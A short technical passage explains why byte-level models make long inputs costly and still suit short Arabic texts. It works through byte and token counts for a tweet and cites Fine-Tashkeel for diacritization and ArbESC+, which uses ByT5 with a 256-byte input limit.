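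A tweet of 20 four-letter words takes 179 bytes with its spaces. If a BERT tokenizer splits it into 30 pieces, the byte sequence is about six times as long. A network that compares every position with every other would make about 36 times as many comparisons on the bytes.

Byte models can still be practical for short Arabic texts. *Fine-Tashkeel* reports that a fine-tuned byte-level model made at least 40% fewer word errors than earlier systems when adding diacritics. *ArbESC+* (2025) uses ByT5 to correct Arabic errors and limits inputs to a length of 256. If that length is measured in bytes, as in ByT5's tokenizer, an input can hold fewer than 30 four-letter Arabic words, so a platform would have to split longer posts before correcting them.
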